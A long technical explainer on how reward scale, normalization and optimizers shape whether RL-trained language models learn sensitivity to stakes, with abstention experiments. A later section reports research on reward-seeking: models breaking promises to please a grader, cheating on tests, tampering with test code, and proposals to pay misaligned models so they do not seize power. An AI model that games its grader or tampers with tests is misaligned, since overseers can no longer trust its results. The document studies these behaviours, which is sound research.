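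Frequent small gradients can therefore outweigh a rare large one. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives an example in which one gradient of size $C > 2$ should outweigh two opposing gradients of size 1. Adam moves to the worst point, while plain gradient descent moves to the best. The example uses a very small $\beta_2$, so Adam's divisor adapts within a step or two.

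With the default $\beta_2$, the large gradient has to be much rarer. Suppose a parameter has a gradient of $+1$ on 9,999 steps and $-20{,}000$ on one. Plain gradient ascent lowers the parameter overall. Under Adam, the large gradient lowers it by about 32 ordinary steps, but the small gradients raise it by about 460 before the next large one, even though the large gradient inflates the divisor and shrinks their steps. A penalty for a rare disaster could lose its influence this way, although many language-model runs are too short to contain such a cycle.

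Adam mostly preserves differences in advantage size within a batch. The code sums the gradients from all the answers before Adam rescales them, so a task with ten times the advantage still contributes ten times as much to the direction of the step. But if only one task uses a parameter, Adam divides that parameter's gradient by the size of its past gradients, which cancels the task's reward scale. A policy with separate parameters for every prompt would therefore learn each prompt at about the same speed, whatever the scale of its rewards. Language models share most parameters between tasks, so differences in scale between tasks still matter.

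### Plain gradient descent

Without Adam, multiplying the rewards by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant, as in the two-action example. This holds if the advantages are mean-centered, the loss has no other terms and no gradient cap is active.

This case also occurs in practice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no momentum and no divisor, and their results matched AdamW's. On mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.0% with SGD and 69.5% with AdamW. SGD needed a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 0.000001 for AdamW, because it doesn't enlarge the tiny gradients as AdamW does.

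They also tried other learning rates for SGD. A rate of 1 worked about as well as 0.1, but the model learned less at 0.01 and training crashed at 10. In a comparable SGD run with mean-centered rewards and a learning rate of 0.1, multiplying the rewards by 10 should therefore do little harm, but multiplying them by 100 would probably crash training. With AdamW, neither change would matter much if $\varepsilon$ were small enough.

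### What a tenfold change does

The table combines these results with those on normalization and the KL penalty. The last row uses the abstention example, with the penalty for an error raised from 1 to 10. The percentage is how confident the policy should be before it answers, according to the training signal.

| Rewards multiplied by 10 | PPO, batch normalization, no KL | PPO, batch normalization, with KL | GRPO, no KL | GRPO, with KL | Mean-centering, no KL | Mean-centering, with KL |
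|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards | No change | KL a tenth as strong | No change | No change | No change | KL a tenth as strong |
| One prompt's rewards | Prompt has 10 times the weight | 10 times the weight; its KL a tenth as strong | No change | No change | Prompt has 10 times the weight | 10 times the weight; its KL a tenth as strong |
| One outcome's reward (error) | 50% → 91% | 50% → 91%; KL weaker against errors | 50% → between 50% and 91% | Same range; KL stronger in groups with errors | 50% → 91% | 50% → 91%; KL weaker against errors |

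Every cell describes training that uses Adam with a negligible $\varepsilon$, where the larger rewards apply from the first step and no earlier code rescales or clips them. The steps are small enough that neither the ratio clip nor the gradient cap has an effect. PPO has an accurate critic that shares no layers with the policy. The KL penalty has a fixed weight, and the code subtracts it from the reward in PPO but adds it to the loss in the other two methods.

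In the first row, PPO and GRPO cancel the change when they divide by a standard deviation. With mean-centering, Adam cancels it instead. The KL penalty keeps its relative strength only under GRPO, which divides the rewards by their standard deviation before adding the penalty.

The second row assumes that prompts share parameters. The tenfold weight is relative to the other prompts. Adam keeps the total step length about the same, so their influence on each step falls.

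The 91% in the last row holds only if most batches contain errors. GRPO's threshold depends on the group size and on how often the policy answers, as in the earlier analysis of abstention. With a KL penalty, training makes answers less likely than under the reference model below the threshold and more likely above it. Under GRPO, an error also raises the standard deviation of its group, which weakens the push from the difference in reward between a correct answer and an abstention but does not weaken the KL penalty.

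## Work out whether the policy could learn that stakes matter

In standard training, the training code scores an answer only after the policy has written it, so the reward is not one of the policy's inputs. If a correct answer earns 1 point on one prompt and 10 on another, and nothing in the prompts indicates the difference, the policy has no way to take more care over the 10-point prompt.

Reward size can still change how fast the policy learns and which tasks influence it most. But the policy is sensitive to stakes only if it acts differently when the payoff is larger. To learn to do that, it needs information about the payoff before it acts, and using that information has to earn it more reward during training.

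### How reward size becomes visible

The simplest way to show a language model the payoff is to write it in the prompt, for example "a correct answer is worth 10 points". A designer can give a game-playing policy the same number as an extra input.

The policy may also pick up on cues that accompany large rewards. It can tell database commands from arithmetic problems. If success on database commands earns a larger reward, and care has the same downside on both tasks, the policy can learn to take more care with databases without learning anything about reward size. "Be careful with databases" and "be careful when a lot is at stake" fit the training data equally well. They lead to different behavior only on a new case, such as an arithmetic problem with a large reward of 10 points.

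Some policies receive their own past rewards as observations. A recurrent network can carry these rewards in its memory from step to step, and a transformer can keep them in its context. An answer in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* explains what such a policy could learn, even from an algorithm as simple as REINFORCE. In a game where the better option occasionally changes, the policy might learn to switch after five failures in a row, because by then a change is more likely than not. In effect, training would have produced a second learner inside the network, which updates its estimate of which option is better and picks the one with the higher expected reward.

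Switching after five failures is right if, for example, the better option succeeds 80% of the time, the worse one 20%, and the prior probability of a change is 1 in 1,000. Each failure multiplies the odds of a change by 4, so five failures multiply them by 1,024. Now suppose that switching deducts 1 point and one round is left. With a prize of 1 point, switching is never worthwhile, because the expected gain before the deduction is at most 0.6 points. With a prize of 10 points, it is worthwhile after six failures. A policy that receives the sizes of earlier prizes as input could apply the right rule in each case, unless the code first clips those rewards to between −1 and 1.

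Return-conditioned policies, such as Decision Transformers, take reward as an input by design. They learn to imitate recorded episodes, with the total reward each episode went on to receive as an input. A user can later specify a high total, and the policy produces the behaviour that accompanied such totals in the recordings.

### Four conditions and a worked example

Making the payoff visible is not enough. For training to teach stake sensitivity, four conditions have to hold:

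- The policy can observe the size of the payoff, or something that goes with it, before it acts.
- The actual reward varies with that observation.
- Something costly, such as tokens or the risk of an error, trades off against the payoff.
- Rescaling and normalization leave that trade-off intact.

Suppose a correct answer earns $S$ points, the prompt states $S$, and the reward subtracts a cost for the tokens used. A short answer is right 60% of the time and costs 0.1 points. A long answer is right 80% of the time and costs 0.4. The average rewards are

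$$\text{short: } 0.6S - 0.1, \qquad \text{long: } 0.8S - 0.4$$

The long answer is better when $0.2S > 0.3$, so when $S$ is above 1.5.

| Points for a correct answer | Token costs | Short answer earns | Long answer earns | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Short |
| 10 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 5.9 | 7.6 | Long |
| 10 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 4 | Short |

When only $S$ rises to 10, the policy should switch to long answers. If the token penalty also rises tenfold, it should switch back, because every reward is then ten times its starting value. The best choice depends on the ratio of $S$ to the token penalty, and raising $S$ matters only because it changes that ratio. With no token penalty, the long answer would be best at every $S$, so the policy would earn no more reward by taking $S$ into account.

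The policy also can't learn that stakes matter if it cannot see $S$ or if the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose half the prompts have $S = 1$ and half have $S = 10$, but the prompts don't include $S$. A long answer then earns 4.0 points on average and a short one 3.2, so the best policy writes long answers for every prompt. If the prompts include $S$ but every correct answer earns 1 point regardless, short answers are best for every prompt, and training teaches the policy to ignore $S$.

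### What normalization does to the lesson

All answers in a GRPO group share the same $S$ and the same per-token penalty, and normalization preserves the outcome ratio within a group. The policy can therefore still learn that stakes matter if groups are large enough. The table shows the average push toward the long answer for a policy that writes short and long answers equally often.

| | $S = 1$ | $S = 10$ | $S = 10$, costs 10 times higher |
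|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | −0.025 | +0.425 | −0.25 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −0.05 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

With groups of eight, GRPO pushes in the right direction in all three cases. Plain gradient ascent pushes toward long answers on 10-point prompts 17 times as hard as it pushes toward short answers on 1-point prompts, so a policy that shares its parameters between prompts could learn to write long answers everywhere before it learned to tell the prompts apart. GRPO reduces this risk because its two pushes are about equally strong.

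With groups of two, the policy learns to write short answers whatever $S$ is, because only the order of the two rewards matters. A long answer gets a higher reward than a short one only if the long answer is right and the short one is wrong, which happens in 32% of mixed pairs at both $S = 1$ and $S = 10$.

Groups of eight can also fail on important tasks that are usually easy. Suppose short answers are right 94% of the time and long ones 98%. At $S = 100$ the long answer is better by 3.7 points. But 72% of groups contain only correct answers, and in those the division magnifies the token cost, as it did the tiny length penalty earlier. The average push is about −0.31, toward short answers. Raising $S$ to a million would not change this, because $S$ cancels in a group whose answers are all correct. A designer who wants extra care on such tasks should therefore use mean-centering or a floor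 on the divisor.

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 interferes with learning that stakes matter in a different way, because it can reverse which answer has the higher average reward. When $S$ is 10 and the costs are ten times higher, every correct answer earns 1 after clipping and every wrong one earns −1. The long answer then averages 0.6 and the short one 0.2, although the short one has the higher average before clipping.

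Even when all four conditions hold, the policy may learn a cruder rule than the designer intended. If the penalty per token is low in every training case, "write more when the stated number is large" earns as much reward as weighing that number against the penalty. The two rules lead to different behavior when the penalty rises. To separate them, the designer can vary $S$ and the penalty per token independently and state both in the prompt.

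A return-conditioned policy gets this example wrong even though it receives the reward as an input. At $S = 10$, the highest reward in the recordings is 9.9, which only short answers that happened to be right can earn. Correct long answers earn 9.6. If a user asks for 9.9, the policy writes a short answer and earns 5.9 on average, when a long one would have earned 7.6. It has learned which behaviour earns the highest reward when it gets lucky, rather than which earns the most on average.

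### Effort settings in current models

Real training runs use rewards much like the one in the example. *xRouter* (2025) trains a language model to decide whether to answer a question itself or to call other models, some of them more expensive. Its reward is

$$R = \text{success} \times (K - \lambda C)$$

where success is 0 or 1, $C$ is the total cost of the calls, $K$ is a bonus for success and $\lambda$ is the weight of the cost. With the accuracies and costs above and $\lambda = 1$, the more expensive option is better when $K$ is above 1.3. Failures earn zero whatever they cost, so a group in which every attempt fails gives no push toward cheapness. The bonus $K$ is fixed, however. The router learns one trade-off between cost and success, and training contains no examples of what to do when success is worth more.

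Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, comes closer to meeting the conditions. According to Raschka, in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, users can choose how much effort the model spends through a system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), and a per-token penalty during training encourages shorter or longer answers. The model can therefore see a cue that corresponds to a real trade-off in the reward. Since only the ratio of $S$ to the token penalty matters, lowering the penalty has the same effect on the best policy as raising the reward for correct answers.

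Thinking Machines also used rewards that favored answering a factual question only when the model was likely to be right. Some prompts encouraged hedging and others forbade it, so that the model would learn when a user prefers a guess to "I don't know". The model learns to follow the user's instructions about effort or hedging, which it could do without learning to judge the stakes from a task's content.

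Experiments on effort settings suggest that models learn something cruder than the ideal trade-off. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on mathematics, science, software and command-line tasks at several effort levels, then looked only at tasks that a model solved at every level. The ideal policy would use little extra computation on those tasks, because more could not raise its accuracy. But the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it took 28 steps instead of 15. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that the model fits to the task.

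That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it was only clear afterward that a low setting was enough. Extra checking can be worthwhile even on a task that turns out to be easy. But this points to a practical limit on how well a policy can learn to respond to stakes. A policy can weigh a larger reward against extra effort only if it can predict how much the effort will help, and Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose an effort level from the task description alone.

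### Paying the model

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making payoffs visible by giving models actual money or computing resources during training. Forethought wants models to prefer modest, likely payments to large, risky ones. A misaligned model with such preferences would rather accept a wage than take its chances on seizing power. The target is a utility function that flattens out as wealth grows:

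$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-aw}$$

Here $w$ is the model's wealth in dollars and $a$ measures its aversion to risk. Forethought's running example uses $a = 0.01$.

In one version, Resource Lottery Training, the model chooses between gambles with stated prizes and probabilities. Training reinforces the choice with the higher expected utility, and the model then receives whatever it wins. With $a = 0.01$, the utilities are:

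| Choice | Sure payment | Even chance of the larger prize | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4, or a 50% chance of $10 | 0.039 | 0.048 | Gamble |
| $40, or a 50% chance of $100 | 0.330 | 0.316 | Sure payment |

Because utility is a curved function of dollars, multiplying every payment by ten changes the best choice, which never happened in the effort example. The policy learns to respond to the absolute size of the payments, even though the absolute size of the reward still doesn't matter. If training gives 1 point for the preferred choice and 0 for the other, GRPO's division causes no problem either, since there are only two possible rewards.

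Forethought recommends this curve partly because it makes choices easy to grade. A model with this utility function makes the same choice between two gambles however rich it is, so the trainer doesn't need to know how much money the model believes it has, or whether it counts payments to other copies of itself as its own.

The more ambitious version, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, leaves the existing rewards as they are. After each step, the developer pays the model an amount that depends on the reward and shows it the payment. The amount is chosen so that utility rises in proportion to reward. Leaving out discounting, a payment $P$ to a model with wealth $w$ has to satisfy

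$$u(w+P) - u(w) = c\,r$$

where $r$ is the reward and $c$ is a constant that sets the general level of pay. Substituting the utility function and solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{1}{1 - c\,r\,e^{aw}}$$

With $a = 0.01$, $c = 0.1$ and no initial wealth, a reward of 5 brings $69 and a reward of 9 brings $230. Suppose the policy can earn a reward of 5 for certain or take an even chance of 9 or 0. Ordinary training favours the sure option, since 5 is more than the gamble's average reward of 4.5. In dollars, the policy has turned down a gamble worth $115 on average for a sure $69, so training for reward has also trained it to be cautious with money. To keep the match exact, the rate of pay rises with wealth, so a reward of 1 brings about $11 at first but $22 once the model has $69. The trainer has to cap both rewards and wealth, or the logarithm becomes undefined.

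The method needs rewards with more than two possible values. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the best policy maximizes its chance of success whatever its attitude to risk. Forethought points out that most training has some finer differences in reward, for example when a model chooses between a short answer and a longer one that is more likely to be right but incurs a length penalty. A trainer could also let the model bet on its own success.

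Forethought proves that expected reward and expected utility rank all policies in the same order. However, the payments don't affect the reward, so a policy that ignores the money gets exactly as much reward as one that values money along the intended curve. Training therefore allows the intended attitude to money but doesn't require it. Lottery training requires more, because the model cannot choose correctly without taking the prizes into account.

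Normalization can also undo the match. The proof concerns the true expected reward, but GRPO's division can favour an option with a lower expected reward, as in the earlier choice between a sure 0.9 and an 80% chance of 1. A developer who combined these payments with small GRPO groups might reward the risk-taking that the payments were supposed to discourage.

Forethought acknowledges that caution about small sums may not extend to enormous ones. It suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. Early experiments with risk-averse training examine such jumps in scale.

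### Is reward the size of an update or a goal?

Whether a policy learns about stakes in a general way depends partly on how reward shapes the model. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that policy-gradient training will not produce systems that mainly try to maximize reward for its own sake. Reward sets the size and sign of each update, which strengthens or weakens the computation that led to the action. A model rewarded for solving equations gets better at solving them, without necessarily having any concept of reward.

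Sam Ringer, another writer on AI alignment, made a similar argument based on the order of events during training. The training code uses the reward only after the policy has acted, so the policy never receives the reward. Baselines and advantages don't change this, because the code also uses them only after the action.

On this view, an action that the policy never tries gets no update, however much reward it would have earned. For example, if a model could raise its score by editing the file that stores the score, but never does so in training, the high score it could have got that way has no effect on the model.

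The simplest objection to this argument is that it covers only part of the system. A critic learns from the reward directly, and in many implementations it shares layers with the policy. Those layers then have to represent how much reward to expect, in whatever units the code uses, and the policy can use the same information. GRPO has no critic, so language models trained with it don't acquire the information this way. Other systems use predicted reward to choose actions. DQN picks the action with the highest predicted value, and some planning programs search for a sequence of moves that their value network rates highly.

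According to the discussion of the switching game, even plain REINFORCE can produce a policy that internally computes how to get reward. The algorithm itself does not represent an environment or a goal, but the network it trains may plan for reward.

Another reply is that a long training run should favour the rule "do what the grader will score highly" over "complete the task". If a model understands its situation well, the first rule gets at least as much reward as the second, and more wherever the grader makes mistakes. Defenders of Turner's view answer that early in training the two rules usually lead to the same actions, so the model could learn either, and a model that already cares about completing tasks may never explore the cases where they differ.

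In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe what each party wants but not how models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

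The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. The absolute rates are harder to interpret. At the earlier point, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, probably because both made the model think about honesty. In a separate test on coding style, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

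Højmark and colleagues also describe what Anthropic found by examining its models' internal activity. A monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where the model wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

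These results are evidence against the strongest version of the update-size view, which holds that a trained model's beliefs about reward don't affect what it does, but they don't refute Turner's actual claim. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, and their definition of reward-seeking includes models that please the grader to achieve some other goal. Turner's later restatement distinguishes the claim from the cheating that people now observe in language models. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended solution to a task, which is different from searching for whatever input makes its reward model produce the highest number.

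A comment on the LessWrong version of that restatement, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, takes a middle position. It suggests that o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Such a model would tamper with test code but would probably not seize control of its reward signal if it could. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise argues that a model might pursue reward on the current episode, but that some similar motivations are at least as plausible.

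### What each view predicts about stakes

Neither account implies that a model trained on larger rewards will believe that more is at stake. On the update-size view, multiplying every reward by the same number changes at most the speed of learning. It also wouldn't change the behavior of a model that deliberately pursued reward, because the best action would stay the same. Such a model would respond to reward size only when a larger reward changed the trade-off with something else, such as a penalty on tokens.

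The views differ on how far a learned trade-off extends. Suppose a policy has learned from stated values of $S$ to write longer answers when correctness pays more. If training only strengthened a habit, that habit should depend on cues like those in training, such as a number of points at the top of the prompt. A model that pursues reward should respond to any information it believes about the payoff, including a document it read months earlier. Højmark and colleagues changed which behaviour the grader supposedly rewards but not the amount, so their experiment supports part of this prediction but doesn't test whether the model responds to the size of the reward.

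Which quantity matters would also depend on the model's goal. If the goal were a high score, it would be the reward before normalization. A model whose goal was to have training reinforce its present behaviour would instead be concerned with the advantage, and GRPO has already removed the overall scale from that.

Language models can also learn sensitivity to stakes without any rewards, from human writing in which people check their work more carefully before surgery than before a quiz and hesitate over large sums of money. A model may therefore be more careful when a prompt mentions a patient's life, even if every correct answer in its reinforcement learning earned 1 point. Both sides of the dispute can accept this. The table compares the behavior expected from each of the three possible sources in a model that has learned the effort trade-off.

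| Change | Habit learned from rewards | Pursuit of reward | Habit learned from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training rewards and costs multiplied by 10 | No change in the best behaviour | No change | No change |
| Prompt states a larger $S$, as in training | More effort | More effort | Perhaps more effort |
| Documents say that the grader now pays more for correctness | Little change | More effort | Little change |
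| Prompt mentions a patient's life, and the grader pays as usual | Little change | No change | More care |

Comparing the model with the same model before reinforcement learning helps identify where its care came from. Care that was already present came from human text or from earlier training on example answers. If the care appears only after reinforcement learning, and only in response to stated points, the rewards are the more likely source.

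Reinforcement learning can also remove a sensitivity to stakes that a model inherited. Suppose a model starts out giving long, careful answers to medical questions because the people it learned from do, and its long and short answers have the accuracies and token penalties of the effort example. If every correct answer earns 1 point whatever the subject, the long answer earns 0.4 on average and the short one 0.5, so training teaches the model to answer medical questions briefly. The designer can prevent this by making a correct medical answer worth more than 1.5 points while leaving the token penalty alone. Multiplying the whole reward on medical prompts by 10, including the token penalty, would not help. With mean-centering, those prompts would count ten times as much in training, and the model would stop giving careful answers sooner.

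## Test a trained model for sensitivity to payoff size

A model that abstains more often when the prompt states a larger penalty for errors may have learned this from its rewards, or it may have already done so before reinforcement learning began. To distinguish these explanations, a test has to vary the payoff stated in the prompt separately from the payoff used in the reward.

### Training runs and test prompts

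The tester trains several copies of one model on the same questions, with the same number of updates, and keeps the original for comparison.

| Copy | Payoff in the training prompts | Payoff in the reward | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Varies | Follows the prompt | Using the stated payoff |
| Fixed reward | Varies in the same way | Constant | Ignoring the stated payoff |
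| Unstated (one copy per payoff) | Absent | Constant, but different for each copy | One level of caution for every prompt |

If the matched copy responds to stated payoffs more strongly than the fixed-reward copy, it learned to do so from the changing reward. If both respond equally, the response came from something else, and testing the original model shows whether it already responded that way. The copies with unstated payoffs show whether the reward can change the general level of caution.

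The test prompts ask every copy the same questions in the same words and change only the numbers. "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Correct answer | Error | Best policy answers when surer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 50% |
| 10 | −10 | 50% |
| 1 | −9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | 90% |

Changing the payoffs from 1 and −1 to 10 and −10 changes only their absolute size, so the best policy stays the same. If the model abstains more or less often, it is responding to size alone. Changing them from 1 and −1 to 1 and −9 changes the ratio, and a model that weighs the payoffs should abstain more. Payoffs of 0.1 and −0.9 test whether the model simply avoids large penalties. Such a model would answer more often at 0.1 and −0.9 than at 10 and −10, although it should answer less often because the penalty is larger relative to the reward.

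Some precautions make the results easier to interpret:

- Include payoffs that were absent from training. After training on penalties of 1, 4 and 19, for example, the tester can try 9 and 99. A model that behaves well only at 1, 4 and 19 has learned responses to particular numbers.
- Check that the questions leave room for a response, by making the model answer each one many times. If it gets no question right between 50% and 90% of the time, even a perfect policy would abstain equally often at both thresholds.
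- Reword the scoring rule without changing the payoffs. This shows how much wording alone changes abstention.
- Look at single questions as well as averages. A model with stable confidence should never decline a question at a threshold of 50% and then answer it at 90%.

### When the reward stops following the prompt

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared matched and fixed rewards by training Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on short factual questions. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold $\tau$, and the reward was $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above $\tau$.

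In the matched runs, the reward used the threshold in the prompt, which was 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90. In the fixed runs, the prompts varied in the same way but the reward always used 0.75. Each set of runs used three random seeds. The main tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which did not appear in training.

When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions the models answered fell by 2.03 percentage points in the matched runs and 2.23 in the fixed runs. Making the reward follow the prompt therefore did not visibly make the models more sensitive. Much of the small response may predate training, because the original model's answer rate also fell, by 1.5 points, on a separate panel of 200 questions.

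Training did make the models more cautious overall. Averaged over the two test thresholds, the original model answered 79% of the questions, the matched models 28% and the fixed models 46%. The matched models scored 0.036 points more per question than the fixed ones, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the fixed models scored higher in one of the three seeds. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether matching the reward to the prompt improves decisions.

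Terven and colleagues got a much stronger response by also training a separate copy of the model to judge whether the original model's answers were correct. A rule outside the model then released an answer only if its estimated chance of being correct exceeded $\tau$. On the 200-question panel, this system's answer rate fell from 42% at $\tau = 0.65$ to 19% at $\tau = 0.85$.

The reward itself may explain part of the difference. When every sampled answer in a group is an attempt, changing $\tau$ shifts every reward by the same amount, which mean-centering cancels. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and is right six times. At $\tau = 0.65$ the rewards are 0.35 and −0.65, and at $\tau = 0.85$ they are 0.15 and −0.85. The training code subtracts the average reward of the other seven answers from each reward, so in both cases a correct answer has an advantage of +0.29 and a wrong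 one −0.86.

The threshold matters once the group contains an abstention. With five correct answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −0.06 at $\tau = 0.65$ and +0.14 at $\tau = 0.85$. The policy can learn when to abstain only from mixed groups like this one, so a model that usually answers all eight times or abstains all eight times learns little about how serious an error is.

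### One penalty per model, or one model for all penalties

The trained ratio has a much clearer effect when each model learns only one. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) proposed Reinforced Hesitation, which uses the reward rule from the earlier abstention example and deducts $\lambda$ points for an error. They trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with Dr. GRPO, which only mean-centres the rewards.

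| Penalty used in training ($\lambda$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 0.1% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 13.0% | 34.4% |
| Wrong | 11.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 2.8% |

They then trained one model on all five penalties. Each prompt stated a randomly drawn penalty, and the reward used that penalty. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

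A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than this combined model. Mohamadi and colleagues explain the result by considering a policy that ignores the stated penalty. Its average reward is

$$P(\text{correct}) - 3.6\,P(\text{wrong})$$

which is exactly what it would earn if the penalty were always 3.6. The policy can therefore improve its reward a great deal by learning one level of caution, here answering when it is at least 78% sure. It has to use the number in the prompt only to earn what remains.

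Even one level of caution can be hard to learn well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, with prompts that allowed it to answer "I don't know" if it was not sure. At the start, answering every problem would have broken even at a penalty of 2.34 for wrong answers. With penalties below that value, the model kept answering. At 1.25 times that value, it still answered 94% of the time, because its accuracy had improved enough to make answering worthwhile. At four times that value, it abstained even on problems that it had always solved before training. The result resembles a partial version of the collapse that Che and colleagues analysed. Training changed how often the model answered overall, without teaching it to separate the problems it could solve from those it couldn't.

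### A model that followed the stated target

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also put the threshold in the prompt. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, drawing a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 for each example and penalizing errors by $t/(1-t)$. The refusal rate did not depend on the stated threshold, and the model refused too often even at $t = 0$, where errors carried no penalty. The researchers suspected that training on so many thresholds made the learning signal too noisy.

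*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reproduced this failure and traced it largely to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so this division cancelled out the size of the penalty.

After removing the division and adjusting the rewards, the study trained a single 4-billion-parameter model that followed the stated target $p$. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, or with a fixed penalty, hardly responded to the same targets.

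The model learned the direction of the rule better than its exact level, reaching only 81% when the target was 90%. But it did more than memorize the training targets, which went up to 90%, because its abstention rate on competition mathematics kept rising steadily when the target was raised to 95%.

The same study tested reward size with the outcome ratio held fixed. It multiplied every payoff for a target $p$ by $(1-p)^b$. For any $b$, the best policy still answers when its chance of being right exceeds $p$.

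| Target | Correct and wrong, $b = 0$ | Correct and wrong, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 and −0.11 | 0.9 and −0.1 |
| 90% | 1 and −9 | 0.1 and −0.9 |

With $b = 0$, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With $b = 0.5$ it learned the difference late, and with $b = 1$ it hardly learned it. The final method raises $b$ from 0 to 1 during training, so the penalties start large and become milder.

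A question that the model gets right 70% of the time shows why this could matter. Compared with abstaining, answering it earns an average of $(1-p)^{b-1}(0.7-p)$:

| Target | Average gain from answering, $b = 0$ | Average gain from answering, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.67 | +0.6 |
| 90% | −2 | −0.2 |

With $b = 1$, the incentive to answer at the low target is three times as large as the incentive to abstain at the high one, so a policy that shares its parameters between prompts can learn to answer at both targets. The relative size of the rewards for different targets therefore affected whether the model learned a rule that was optimal whatever the reward size.

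Terven and colleagues used the same payoffs as the $b = 1$ version, which may be another reason why their models responded so weakly.

### How much the wording does

How a prompt offers abstention can matter far more than the payoff it states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below $t$. Abstaining scored $t$, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting $t$ from all three scores gives the payoffs that Terven and colleagues used, so the best policy is the same.

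At $t = 0.75$, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

With the added line, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at $t = 0.5$, so the rate had little room to rise. This ceiling does not fully explain the result, because four other models that abstained between 38% and 66% of the time increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

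Other changes of wording also had large effects. At $t = 0.75$, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%. A sentence that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced 55%. Decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. In the worst case, for 40% of the questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one.

A careless tester could easily mistake this for sensitivity to stakes. The models abstained 4% of the time with neither the scoring rule nor the added line, and more than 90% with both. Only the comparison between thresholds, with the wording held fixed, shows that the number had almost no effect.

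Moon also tried to train the missing behaviour into OLMo 3 7B, one of the tested models, using example decisions instead of rewards. The examples showed a decision to answer only when the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold. One version was trained on two thresholds, and a later one on four.

| Share of questions answered at a threshold of | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
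| Trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 64% | 27% | 5% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at the lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen, than at 0.5. Training on four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but it also used 50% more examples, which may have helped. Even this version failed a test that Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at unseen thresholds did not match its training rule closely enough.

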